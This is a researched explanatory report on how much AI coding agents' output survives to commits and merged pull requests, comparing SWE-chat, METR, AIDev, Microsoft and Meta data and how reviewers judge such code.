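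The same survey partly supports the objection. The share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after ten minutes did not correlate with how productive developers felt. The acceptance rate is thus a reasonable, if rough, measure of whether people find a tool helpful, and it can be high even where much of the accepted code is later rewritten or deleted.

De Moor and colleagues note, drawing on earlier research, that developers often accept a suggestion first and check it later, because stopping to read it would break their concentration. The log records an acceptance whether or not they ever check it.

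## Measuring how much agent-written code reaches a commit

The main public source of data on commit survival is *SWE-chat*, because its session logs include the code that developers deleted before committing.

### How SWE-chat follows each line

The September 2026 release contains almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users and more than 700 public repositories (the online folders that hold a project's files and history). The users had installed a free logging tool from the company Entire. The tool saves each session on a separate branch of the project and links it to the resulting commit.

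To see which lines survived, Baumann and colleagues start from the files as they were before the session and replay the agent's edits in order. After each edit, they compare the file with its previous state and label the new lines as the agent's. They then check which of those lines are in the commit. They use this to calculate coding efficiency, which is the committed share of all the lines the agent wrote, and the code survival rate, which is the same share but leaves out lines the agent overwrote itself.

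They also sort sessions by who wrote the committed code. The agent wrote at least 99% of it in vibe coding sessions, some but less than 99% in collaborative sessions, and none in human-only sessions. The table compares the September release with the first one, from April.

| Release and sessions | Coding efficiency | Code survival rate | Deleted by the user, of all lines written |
|---|---|---|---|
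| September, overall | 59.4% | 65.4% | 29.8% |
| April, overall | 44.3% | 50.3% | 42.2% |
| April, collaborative | 38.2% | 44.1% | 46.9% |
| April, vibe coding | 59.0% | 64.6% | 30.9% |

In September, users deleted almost three quarters of the lines that did not reach a commit. The agent overwrote the rest or users rewrote them by hand, and these lines made up about 11% of all lines written.

A session can succeed even if some of the agent's code is deleted. In the April data, fewer than half of the agents' lines survived, but a language model that rated each session's success from 0 to 100 gave 90% of sessions a score of at least 50.

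The 59% could be too high or too low. It covers only the 47.7% of sessions whose lines the researchers could match unambiguously to a commit. Code that a user moves to another file or reworks counts as lost, which makes the rate too low. The logs also omit abandoned sessions, which makes it too high. If agents wrote one line in abandoned work for every four in the logs, the true rate would be 47.5%. A company that logs its own sessions can avoid overstating the rate in this way by keeping the abandoned ones.

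The users are also unusual. They adopted a new tool early and agreed to publish their logs, and 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. Developers at a bank or a hospital may keep more or less of the code that agents write.

### Why the figure rose from 44% to 59%

Readers who look up *SWE-chat* may find the April release, which gave 44% instead of 59% and covered almost 6,000 sessions from just over 200 repositories. Baumann and colleagues list what changed between the releases but do not isolate a cause of the increase. The newer data run to September and include later models and many new users and projects.

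The growth of vibe coding, from under 20% of sessions in February to over 50% in recent months, may explain part of the rise. Users keep more of the agent's code when vibe coding, so this shift alone would raise the average. But it cannot explain the whole rise, because if users had kept the same share of code in each mode as in April, even a dataset made up entirely of vibe coding would reach only 59.0%, just short of the 59.4% reported. Unless the counting method changed, users must have kept more of the code in at least one mode.

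Coding efficiency rose by 15 percentage points, mostly because user deletions fell by 12 points. The drop in deletions could mean the agents' code improved, or that people became less careful about what they commit.

### Better code or less checking

The same uncertainty applies to vibe coding. Baumann and colleagues suggest that agents may produce code closer to what the user wants in these sessions, or that users may examine it less. A high survival rate could therefore mean that the code is better or that more flaws get through.

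Users' objections are one sign that they are paying attention. In the September data, users interrupted the agent or pushed back in 50.2% of turns, where a turn is one prompt and the agent's response to it. Pushback can be a correction, a rejection or a report that something doesn't work. In April, users pushed back after 39% of turns whichever mode they were in, so vibe coders objected about as often as everyone else. This is some evidence that vibe coders don't simply accept everything the agent produces.

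It is weak evidence, though, because people can push back without reading any code. A user who complains about a broken button may only have run the program, which won't reveal a security hole. The security scan in *SWE-chat* flagged more new problems per line in vibe-coded commits, which is consistent with users checking less.

Vibe coders also changed their goal less often, in 5% of sessions compared with 10% in the other modes, so they would have had less code to discard for reasons unrelated to its quality. Some of the difference may also come from how the researchers sorted the sessions. If a user throws away most of the agent's attempt and writes the feature by hand, the session counts as collaborative. Bad sessions therefore tend to move from the vibe-coding group to the collaborative group and lower its rate.

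Survival rates cannot show whether vibe-coded work survives because people check it less. A team could get better evidence by having a reviewer judge samples of committed agent code from both modes without knowing which mode each sample came from. If the vibe-coded sample had as few flaws as the other, lighter checking would be a much less plausible explanation.

The label "correction" includes users who change their minds, with prompts such as "actually, let's do X instead", so the 50.2% is not an error rate for agents either. A language model assigned the labels. In a test on 100 prompts, its labels matched those of human annotators 79% of the time on whether a prompt was pushback at all.

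### METR's trial with early-2025 tools

An older and lower figure comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

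The experiment found a 19% slowdown, which developers mistook for a speedup. It also found that they accepted less than 44% of the code Cursor generated. The researchers took usage data from Cursor's dashboard, which counts lines suggested and accepted, but had it for only 13 of the 16 developers.

Becker and colleagues' figure resembles the 44% in the April release of *SWE-chat* only by coincidence, because they counted code that developers accepted in the editor, whereas *SWE-chat* counts code that reached a commit. All the developers in the trial said they had to modify AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. The share of AI code that survived to a commit in the trial was therefore probably well below 44%.

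The rate was low partly because the developers knew their projects extremely well, the projects had strict standards, and 75% of the developers said they read every line the AI wrote. Developers also sometimes rejected an attempt and tried again with a different prompt, which lowered the rate further. A developer who rejects two attempts and accepts a third of the same length has an acceptance rate of 33%, even though the AI's code solved the problem.

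METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) did not report a new acceptance rate, so the 44% figure still applies only to early-2025 tools. It estimated that developers from the original trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI and new recruits 4% faster, but both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have slowed developers down.

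METR considers the new data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. An acceptance rate from this experiment would probably be too low, because the missing developers and tasks are those for which AI was expected to help most. *SWE-chat* has roughly the opposite problem, because its users like agents enough to install a tool that logs them.

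### Why two studies of chat code seem to disagree

Developers also copy code from chat assistants. Two studies of this code seem to contradict each other. One found that people changed most of it, and the other found that they mostly used it unchanged.

*On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (Wittig, Mailach and colleagues, 2026) followed student teams who spent four months building a web application with help from GPT-4. In a sample of 150 conversations that had produced code, students had committed code from 83, or 55%. By the final release, they had changed 74% of this code, and it had lasted about 15 days on average before a change.

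The 74% describes what happened to code after the commit, not the share that students refused. It also doesn't show that the code was bad. Most participants were building their first proper software project, and a new application changes constantly as students add features and learn what they are doing. The researchers did not measure how much of the students' handwritten code changed in the same period. If that share was also around 74%, the rate of change would not be specific to AI-generated code.

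The study also suggests that committing code doesn't necessarily mean developers are satisfied with the chatbot. Teams whose chatbot automatically received extra information about the project committed code from 68% of the sampled conversations, compared with 46% for teams with the ordinary chatbot, but rated it less helpful on average. With only 50 conversations per group, both differences could be due to chance.

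Schön, Amjad and colleagues studied refactoring, improving the structure of code without changing what it does, in *Patterns of Developer Adoption of LLM-Generated Code Refactoring Suggestions* (2026). They collected 169 commits from 2023 whose messages linked to a ChatGPT conversation, and compared the 440 changed files with the code ChatGPT had suggested. Developers mostly used the suggestions unchanged or picked out the parts they wanted. In 344 of the files (78%), every token in the committed file also appeared in the suggestion.

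This selection makes adoption look almost universal. Developers link to a conversation when they have used something from it, so the sample leaves out suggestions that they rejected completely. The researchers also matched each file to the most similar suggestion in the conversation, so if a developer rejected three drafts and used the fourth, only the fourth counted.

Of the 440 files, 407 came from a single repository. One project in the sample used a script that sent a request to ChatGPT, extracted the code from the answer and committed it. Many of the suggestions used unchanged came from this kind of automation, and a developer may not have looked at them before the commit, so "used unchanged" does not mean that a developer approved the code. Many of the unchanged suggestions were also for simple jobs, such as renaming variables or reorganising files, where there is little to correct.

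The two results are therefore compatible. Students changed most of their committed code over several months of building something new, while the refactoring commits show code as it was when developers adopted it, and most of those commits come from one project. Neither result measures how often developers in general keep code from a chat assistant.

### Waydev's claim that acceptance falls to 10–30%

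TechCrunch's *“Tokenmaxxing” is making developers less productive than they think* reports a claim by Alex Circei, chief executive of Waydev, which sells software for analysing developers' work. Circei says that managers see acceptance rates of 80% to 90% but miss the revisions that engineers make in the following weeks. These revisions reportedly lower the "real-world acceptance rate" to between 10% and 30% of generated code.

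TechCrunch attributes the numbers to Circei and cites no report or method for them. Waydev works with 50 customers that employ more than 10,000 engineers, so it may well have a lot of data, but TechCrunch does not say how many of these customers the figures cover. Waydev was also releasing tools to track the problem Circei described, and TechCrunch notes that analytics companies have an incentive to highlight the problems they find.

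The article's description of the rate as going "down between 10% and 30%" is also ambiguous. Most readers will take it to mean down *to* that range. If it means down *by* 10 to 30 percentage points, 50% to 80% of the code would remain, which is a much smaller drop.

On the dramatic reading, developers would have to revise or delete, within weeks, between 63% and 89% of the code they had accepted. Part of that drop could happen before the commit, because a developer may approve every edit as it appears and still leave many of the lines out. Users in *SWE-chat* left out about 40% of the code agents wrote. But for the share that survives to fall from the 59% they committed to 10–30%, developers would still have to change or delete between half and five sixths of the committed lines soon afterwards.

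As with inline suggestions, the acceptance rate could depend heavily on the unit of measurement. Suppose Waydev counts a block of code as no longer accepted once anyone edits any part of it. If each line in a 20-line block has a 7% chance of being edited, independently of the others, about 23% of blocks will remain untouched (0.93^20). The same code would then have an acceptance rate of 93% by lines and 23% by blocks. If Waydev counts lines instead, a 23% rate would mean that developers had changed most of the code.

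Waydev's 10–30% figure also depends on what counts as a revision. An engineer who extends a function two weeks later to add a feature has revised accepted code without rejecting it. TechCrunch cites other analytics companies that report steep increases in churn, but those increases cannot be converted into a share of code kept unless the starting level is known. Waydev is a vendor, and outsiders cannot check its figure unless it publishes its unit, time window and definition of a revision.

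## Measuring how many agent pull requests are merged

Researchers judge agents that work alone mostly by their merge rate, and most published rates come from one dataset.

### The AIDev dataset

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) covers 932,791 pull requests that five agents had opened on GitHub by 1 August 2025. Most studies use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars. GitHub users bookmark projects they like by starring them, so the threshold removes many personal experiments.

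*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* reports that projects had merged 24,014 of the 33,596 agent pull requests, or 71.5%. Pull requests that were still open count as not merged.

| Agent | Pull requests | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% |
| All five | 33,596 | 71.5% |

Codex opened 65% of these pull requests, so the overall rate mostly reflects how Codex did. Without Codex it would be 50.9%.

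The merge rate also varied with the task. It was 84% for documentation, 79% for changes to the automated checks, 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance improvements. All five agents had a higher rate for documentation than for performance, so the difference isn't only due to which agent did which work. The agent mattered too. Projects merged 61% of Copilot's documentation changes, compared with 68% of Codex's performance improvements, which were Codex's weakest category.

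These rates describe agents in mid-2025. Codex and Copilot's agent had been available for less than three months when the data ended.

### Comparison with human pull requests

*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) compares agent pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars with about 6,600 human ones from the same projects. It uses an earlier version of the dataset, which ends on 22 June 2025. The last two columns of the table are calculated from its figures.

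| Author | Merged | Rejected | Still open | Merged, of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 76.8% | 16.1% | 7.1% | 82.7% |
| Codex | 65.3% | 21.3% | 13.4% | 75.4% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 32.7% | 14.8% | 61.6% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 21.5% | 27.1% | 70.5% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 48.4% | 2.7% | 50.3% |
| Copilot | 38.2% | 32.1% | 29.7% | 54.3% |

People had a larger share of their pull requests merged than any agent by either calculation, but the ranking of the agents changes. Nearly a third of Copilot's pull requests were still open, so it ranks last if open pull requests count as failures and above Devin if they are left out. The first method assumes that projects will merge none of the open pull requests. The second assumes that they will merge them at the same rate as the others, which is probably too high for those that have waited for months.

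Documentation was an exception to the human lead. Projects merged 88.6% of Codex's documentation changes and 76.5% of those by people.

The 76.8% merge rate for human pull requests is not directly comparable to the 71.5% for all agents in the larger AIDev subset, because that subset includes less popular projects, covers almost six more weeks, and has a far larger share of Codex pull requests.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) gives somewhat newer figures. It covers pull requests from Python projects with at least 100 stars up to 20 November 2025, excluding open pull requests. Projects had merged 7,293 of 9,428 agent pull requests (77.4%), compared with 84% to 86% of human ones. The agent figure again depends heavily on Codex and drops to about 55% without it.

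Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also divided each project's period of agent use into four equal parts. The estimated chance of merging was 65.4% in the first part and 67.7% in the last, and none of the differences between parts was statistically significant. On this evidence, projects did not become noticeably more likely to merge agent pull requests as they gained experience with them. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that Devin's merge rate rose from about 60% to about 80% over 32 weeks ending in July 2025, while the rates of the other four agents stayed roughly level.

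### How filters change the rate

Studies that start from the same AIDev data report quite different merge rates, because they keep different pull requests.

| Pull requests kept | Number | All agents | Codex | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 stars, open ones counted as not merged | 33,596 | 71.5% | 82.6% | 43.0% |
| At least 500 stars, closed | 11,048 | 61.3% | n/a | n/a |
| The same, without those that only bots reviewed | 9,799 | 63.1% | 71.0% | 58.7% |
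| Over 100 stars, closed, permissive licence, review or comment by someone other than the creator | 7,156 | 69.3% | 77.9% | 68.0% |

The second and third rows come from Peralta and colleagues, and the last from Pinna and colleagues. The three rates for Copilot are 43%, 59% and 68%, though they all come from the same dataset.

The merge rate in the second row is ten points lower than in the first, even though the second row leaves out open pull requests, and leaving them out can only raise the rate. The requirement of 500 stars removed many pull requests by Codex, whose share of the data falls from 65% in the first row to 41% in the third. Projects with more stars also merged a smaller share of Codex's pull requests.

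The last row has nearly the same overall rate as the first because two differences offset each other. Codex makes up only 28% of the last row's sample, which lowers the average, but the other four agents all have higher rates than in the first row, which raises it. Two studies can therefore both report an overall rate of about 70% with different rates for every agent.

*Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) gives a more extreme example of how the mix of agents can distort a comparison of merge rates. Pull requests with a line naming a co-author had a merge rate of 55.6%, compared with 77.5% for those without one. Codex, which accounted for half of the pull requests and had a high merge rate, almost never added the line. When the researchers removed Codex, the merge rate was 23.7 points higher for pull requests with the line than for those without it.

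### Selection before the pull request opens

A merge rate covers only the changes that someone submitted. Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks and 50 of the results are good enough to merge. If the user submits every result as a pull request, the merge rate is 50%. If the user first discards 40 of the bad results, the project receives 60 pull requests and merges 50, so the merge rate is 83% even though the agent's work is the same.

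The agents in AIDev differ in whether work can be discarded before a pull request exists. Codex's web version shows a finished change to the user, who then decides whether to open a pull request. Claude Code and Cursor mostly run on the developer's own machine, where the developer can also discard work before anyone else sees it. Copilot's agent opens its pull request when it starts the task, so its failed attempts are public too. Some of Codex's lead over Copilot probably comes from this difference, but AIDev can't show how much because it has no record of the changes that Codex users discarded.

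Users also choose which projects to use agents in, and some projects merge nearly everything. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined code that sets up servers and networks. Of the agent pull requests whose authors did not disclose the agent's involvement, 87.4% were successful, compared with 78.9% of human pull requests. Within the same project, however, the agents' merge rate was 4 percentage points lower than people's, so their apparent lead came from which projects people used them in.

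Mazloomzadeh and colleagues adjusted for the project with a statistical model. If p is the chance that a project merges a given pull request, the model is

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = constant + agent effect + period effect + project effect

The project effect is high for projects that merge most of the pull requests they receive. Setting it to its average gives an estimate of each agent's merge rate in a typical project. Codex's rate drops from 90.0% in the raw data to 73.5%, and Claude Code's rises from 75.8% to 84.3%. This removes Codex's 14-point lead, though the difference between the adjusted rates could be due to chance. The adjustment cannot correct for users who discard bad work before anyone else sees it, or for differences in the tasks they give the agents.

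Merge rates also depend on who submits the pull request. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* found that projects merged 83.8% of 567 Claude Code pull requests from early 2025, far above the 59.0% in AIDev. The researchers excluded pull requests that were still open and those for which they could not find a human pull request by the same author in the same project. The second exclusion favours people who contribute to a project regularly. Projects merged 91.0% of the same people's human pull requests, about 7 points more than their Claude Code ones.

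### Why projects reject agent pull requests

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* sampled 600 rejected pull requests from AIDev and assigned one main reason for rejection to each of the 562 that were still accessible.

| Main reason | Pull requests | Share of 562 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody engaged with it before it closed | 228 | 41% |
| Another pull request already did the work | 142 | 25% |
| The change failed the build or the tests | 99 | 18% |
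| The code was incorrect or incomplete | 34 | 6% |
| The project did not want the feature | 24 | 4% |
| Other | 35 | 6% |

Reviewers or automated checks found faulty code in about a quarter of these cases, and many of the 228 that closed without human involvement may have been faulty too. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, 59 of the 92 rejected pull requests had no explanation either.

Across all of AIDev, unmerged pull requests tended to be larger and to fail more automated checks. Each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of merging. For a pull request with a 75% chance of being merged (odds of 3 to 1), one failed check would lower the chance to about 72%, and three would lower it to about 65%. This effect is modest, perhaps because pull request authors often fix the problem or because some checks fail for reasons unrelated to the change.

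Maintainers can reject a pull request for its size even if the code is sound. One closed a large Claude Code pull request in favour of "smaller, more focused PRs", because those would be easier to review. Agents make this problem more common when they combine several tasks in one pull request. In a sample of merged pull requests, 40% of those by Claude Code had more than one purpose, compared with 12% of those by humans.

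### How much merged pull requests change first

A merged pull request may have been revised after it was submitted. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* counted a pull request as unrevised if it had a single commit when it was merged. By this measure, 45.1% of the merged Claude Code pull requests were revised, compared with 41.5% of the human ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

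Among revised pull requests by Claude Code, the lines changed after the first submission amounted to a median of 94% of that submission's size. The figure for human pull requests was 121%.

Of the 214 revised Claude Code pull requests, 102 had at least one bug fix after the first submission, 62 had changes to documentation and 58 had restructuring. In one case, the agent's code only issued a warning when a file operation failed, and a revision made the program stop instead. The 102 with bug fixes are 21% of all merged Claude Code pull requests in the study. This is a rough lower limit on how many were submitted with a fault, since it leaves out faults nobody noticed.

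Claude was named as co-author on 34% of the revision commits, so people did not make all of these revisions by hand. The 45.1% is the share that somebody thought needed more work, not the share that a person rewrote.

Peralta and colleagues found visible reviewer involvement in only 15.4% of 364 merged pull requests from all five agents. In half of these cases the agent revised its code after feedback, and in the other half a reviewer added commits. Reviewers were visibly involved in 29 of 49 merged pull requests by Copilot, but in only 1 of 167 by Codex. Codex users may have asked for revisions before they opened the pull request, and researchers can't see those.

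### Ten months in one project

Microsoft has published a detailed account of Copilot's agent in dotnet/runtime, which contains the core of its .NET software platform. The project has about 14 million lines of code, and its maintainers are strict because a fault could affect millions of developers. Microsoft sells Copilot and so has an interest in the result, but the pull requests are public, so anyone can recount them.

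Between 19 May 2025 and 22 March 2026, maintainers asked the agent for 878 pull requests. They merged 535 and closed 253, and 90 were still open. Microsoft leaves out the open ones:

535 ÷ (535 + 253) = 67.9%

Counting the open pull requests as not merged, as in the main AIDev figures, gives a merge rate of 60.9%. If the maintainers merged all 90 of them, the rate would be 71.2%. By Microsoft's calculation, the merge rate for human pull requests was 87.1% for the company's own developers and 79.7% for outside contributors.

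Users in this project also can't discard work in private, so abandoned tasks lower the merge rate. In 59 of the pull requests the agent changed no lines, often because the developer had dropped the task or the problem was already solved. The maintainers closed 56 of these. Without them, the merge rate would be 73.1%.

#### The effect of setup

In May 2025 the merge rate was 41.7%. The agent had no instructions for building the project, and a firewall stopped it from downloading the packages it needed, so it was submitting code it could neither compile nor test. The team then opened the firewall and wrote an instruction file, which it has kept extending. In the first three months of 2026 the merge rate was about 71%.

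Microsoft compares the merge rate of pull requests from before the first setup changes (38.1%) with that of all later ones (69%), and concludes that preparation was the main cause of the increase. Preparation plausibly helped, since any developer would struggle without being able to run the code, but the size of its effect is much less certain. The team made its first changes within the same month, so the 38.1% is based on at most 24 pull requests. The later pull requests also benefited from better models and from maintainers who had learned which tasks to assign.

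The monthly merge rate appears to have risen twice. From June to October it varied between 59% and 70%, with few pull requests in most months. From November it stayed between 69% and 72%. The setup changes in May can explain the first rise but not the second, which could come from newer models, further instructions or a better choice of tasks.

#### Which tasks succeeded

| Task | Pull requests | Merged, of those decided |
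|---|---|---|
| Removing or cleaning up code | 77 | 84.7% |
| Testing | 99 | 75.6% |
| Refactoring | 86 | 69.7% |
| Bug fixes | 317 | 69.4% |
| Documentation | 52 | 68.1% |
| Updates and upgrades | 44 | 67.4% |
| New features | 131 | 64.5% |
| Performance | 46 | 54.5% |
| Other | 26 | 11.5% |

Performance pull requests had low merge rates both here and in AIDev. Part of the reason is that the maintainers hold them to a higher standard and refuse any performance change without measurements that show a benefit. They closed one pull request with hundreds of lines of working code after tests showed that the idea behind it didn't improve performance.

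Changes of up to 10 lines had the highest merge rate, at 80%. The rate fell to 64% for changes of 101 to 500 lines, but rose to 72% above 1,000 lines. Microsoft says this is because the largest changes were mostly mechanical jobs with a clear scope. Size may therefore matter less than how precisely someone can describe the task.

The agent's merged pull requests added about 95,000 lines, of which 65.7% were tests, 29.6% were production code and 4.7% were other files. In a sample of 500 merged pull requests by humans, tests made up 49.9% of added lines and production code 38.5%. About 28,000 of the agent's lines were therefore code that users of .NET would run. Using all 95,000 lines to estimate how many flawed lines reach production would overstate the amount of production code more than threefold.

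#### What people changed and what they closed

People pushed their own commits to 280 of the agent's 535 merged pull requests, or 52%. Someone other than the author did so in 10% of merged human pull requests. Maintainers often found it faster to fix a detail than to explain it to the agent. Only 30% of the agent's merged pull requests needed no further commits after a person commented.

Pull requests with human commits had a merge rate of 86.2%, compared with 55.1% for those without. Human help may not account for the whole 31-point gap, because maintainers are more likely to spend time on a change they already want and have no reason to repair one they plan to close.

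Microsoft had a language model sort the 253 closed pull requests by reason. The largest group, 112, were drafts that had been abandoned or that the project closed automatically after 30 days without activity. The model attributed 41 closures to a wrong approach, which is 5% of all decided pull requests. Microsoft blames the abandoned drafts on poor backlog management rather than on the agent. That is too generous as a general rule, since people may have left some drafts inactive because they thought the code was poor.

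#### Reverts

Developers later reverted 3 of the agent's 535 merged pull requests (0.6%) and 33 of the 4,251 other merged pull requests (0.8%), which include automated updates as well as human work. At the second rate, about 4 of the agent's would have been reverted, so 3 is no evidence that its code was better. With so few reverts, the agent's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.6%.

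Problems in the agent's code also had less time to appear, because maintainers requested 518 of the 878 pull requests in 2026, less than three months before the count. Microsoft found reverts by searching the titles of later pull requests, which misses faults that developers fixed in other ways. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports a revert rate of 6.1% for Codex in AIDev projects, which suggests that studies count reverts very differently.

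#### Other Microsoft projects

Microsoft gives figures for six more of its projects over the same ten months. Across all seven, maintainers merged 68.6% of the decided pull requests by Copilot's agent, and the rates for individual projects ranged from 64.8% to 79.7%. Microsoft's account suggests that agents do better in new projects, which have fewer old conventions to learn, but seven projects are too few to separate the effect of a project's age from that of its size, its maintainers and the tasks they chose. The rates also don't consistently follow age. A project begun in 2025 had a rate of 77.3%, but the compiler project Roslyn, which has decades of history, reached 74.7%, and Aspire, which dates from 2023, had the lowest rate at 64.8%.

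### Meta's repair agent

Engineers at Meta accepted a much smaller share of an agent's work. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that tries to repair code when a test fails. From February to April 2025, it proposed 1,589 fixes. Engineers reviewed 1,285 of them and merged 405, which is 25.5% of all proposed fixes and 31.5% of those reviewed.

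The low rate is surprising at first, because all 1,589 fixes had already passed several checks. The agent had to make the failing test pass, a language model then judged the quality of the fix, and Meta's automated system built and tested the result.

The main difference from dotnet/runtime is that nobody at Meta asked for the fixes. A failing test started the agent automatically, and the fix went to an engineer who might know nothing about it. Some engineers replied that they lacked the background to review the change. In Microsoft's project, a maintainer picked a task, often because it looked suitable for the agent, and wanted the result.

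A failing test at a large company is urgent, so its owner may fix it before the agent's proposal arrives, which makes even a correct proposal useless. Maddila and colleagues read 100 of the engineers' comments, and 47 were about tests that somebody had already fixed or that failed only intermittently. In response, the team made the agent confirm that a test was still failing before starting work, and withhold its proposal if an engineer had already produced a fix.

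Model quality probably mattered too. The agent ran on versions of Meta's Llama that predate the tools Microsoft used, and it solved 42.3% of test failures in the team's own benchmark. The two companies' figures can't separate the effect of model quality from that of choosing tasks by hand.

Some rejected fixes still helped engineers. In 19 of the 100 comments, engineers found a partly correct solution useful, for instance because it pointed them to the right file. Some then wrote the final version themselves, and a merge rate does not count the agent's contribution in those cases.

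For a company deciding whether to run such an agent, the effort of reviewing its proposals matters as much as the merge rate. Engineers at Meta got 405 fixes that nobody had to request, but they also reviewed 880 proposals that they didn't use, or about two for every fix that was merged.

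## Judging what a reviewer's approval says about quality

A merged pull request shows that somebody accepted the code. This is good evidence of quality if reviewers approve most sound code and send back most flawed code, but no evidence if they approve both equally often. A merge rate can't show which is the case, so researchers have to test reviewers directly or look for signs of how carefully they work.

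### METR's experiment with maintainers

In March 2026, METR published an experiment on whether code that passes its tests would also satisfy a project's maintainers. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of each problem and writes a patch, a set of changes meant to solve it. An automated grader then tests the patch.

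METR recruited four active maintainers from three of these projects, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written for 95 of the problems. 265 of the patches had passed the grader. METR used the other 31, which had failed, only for a separate check.

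The maintainers worked on GitHub, in a private copy of each project as it was at the time of the problem. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable. They knew some patches came from people, but not which ones. The projects' automated checks did not work on the old code, so METR told the maintainers the patches had passed tests. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, which made the review more lenient than usual.

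As a control, the maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged, and approved only 68% of them.

Many of the rejections were probably over details, since the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, so we can't conclude that a third of the code in these projects is bad. But the rejections do show that competent reviewers often reach different decisions about the same code, which makes a single approval or rejection fairly weak evidence of quality.

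### Adjusting for inconsistent reviewers

If maintainers reject 32% of patches that were once good enough to merge, a model that wrote code exactly as well as those developers would score only 68%. METR therefore divides each model's approval rate by the human one:

adjusted approval rate = share of model patches approved ÷ share of human patches approved

A model with a 34% approval rate gets an adjusted rate of 34 ÷ 68 = 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because all the original human patches pass the grader.

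Averaged over the five models, the adjusted approval rate was 24.2 percentage points below the share of patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The averages in this table follow from those two gaps.

| Measure | Average of five models | Gap to the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 57.6% | n/a |
| Approved by maintainers | 22.7% | 34.9 points |
| Approved, adjusted (22.7 ÷ 0.68) | 33.4% | 24.2 points |

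METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected. Maintainers approved about 39% of the patches that passed, or 58% after the adjustment. METR summarizes this by saying that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass.

The adjustment assumes that inconsistent reviewing reduces approvals of human and AI patches by the same proportion. It also uses only 47 human patches, so the true human approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 15 and 29 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty, but the gap is clear at either end of the range.

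The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so we can't tell whether the project has higher standards or that person does.

METR checked whether the maintainers were rejecting AI patches over minor problems by counting a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The models' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores.

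### Why maintainers rejected patches that passed

The maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it did not properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A careful maintainer would reject a patch for any of these reasons, but users are likely to notice only the first two problems.

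The mix of faults that maintainers found varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly solving the problem. More of Claude Opus 4's patches had poor code quality as their only fault, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on that. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

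Each model had one attempt and could not respond to the review, so a patch that needed one small correction counted as a failure. Human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems, and it does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The study also used only one benchmark and one agent setup, and the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches.

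The newest model in the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with later models. METR found that approval rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but it calls this weak evidence. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was only 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

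Some maintainers have noticed a marked improvement in AI contributions since then. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, De Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80% of pull requests to his software library now involve AI. He says AI fixes went from "flat-out wrong" to roughly right within a year. This is one person's experience, but it is a reason not to apply METR's 24-point gap to current models.

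### How careful ordinary review is

METR paid its maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. Most code gets less attention. Votazz (2026) describes a study of the AIDev dataset in which 61% of agent pull requests got no review before somebody merged or closed them. Only about 10% of the reviewed ones had exclusively human reviewers. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites a GitHub figure that more than one in five reviews on the platform involves an agent. An approval may therefore mean only that one model accepted another model's code.

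Human code often goes through without comment too. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, describes earlier work in which the median pull request had no line comments, whether a person or an agent had written it. Skipping review does seem to do harm, since *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) found that agent code needed more maintenance in projects that merged more code without review.

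#### Duplicated code

Even when people review agent code, they may overlook problems that tests don't reveal. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks at one such problem, in which agents write a new function when the project already has one that does the same job. If a developer later fixes a bug in one copy, the other may still have it.

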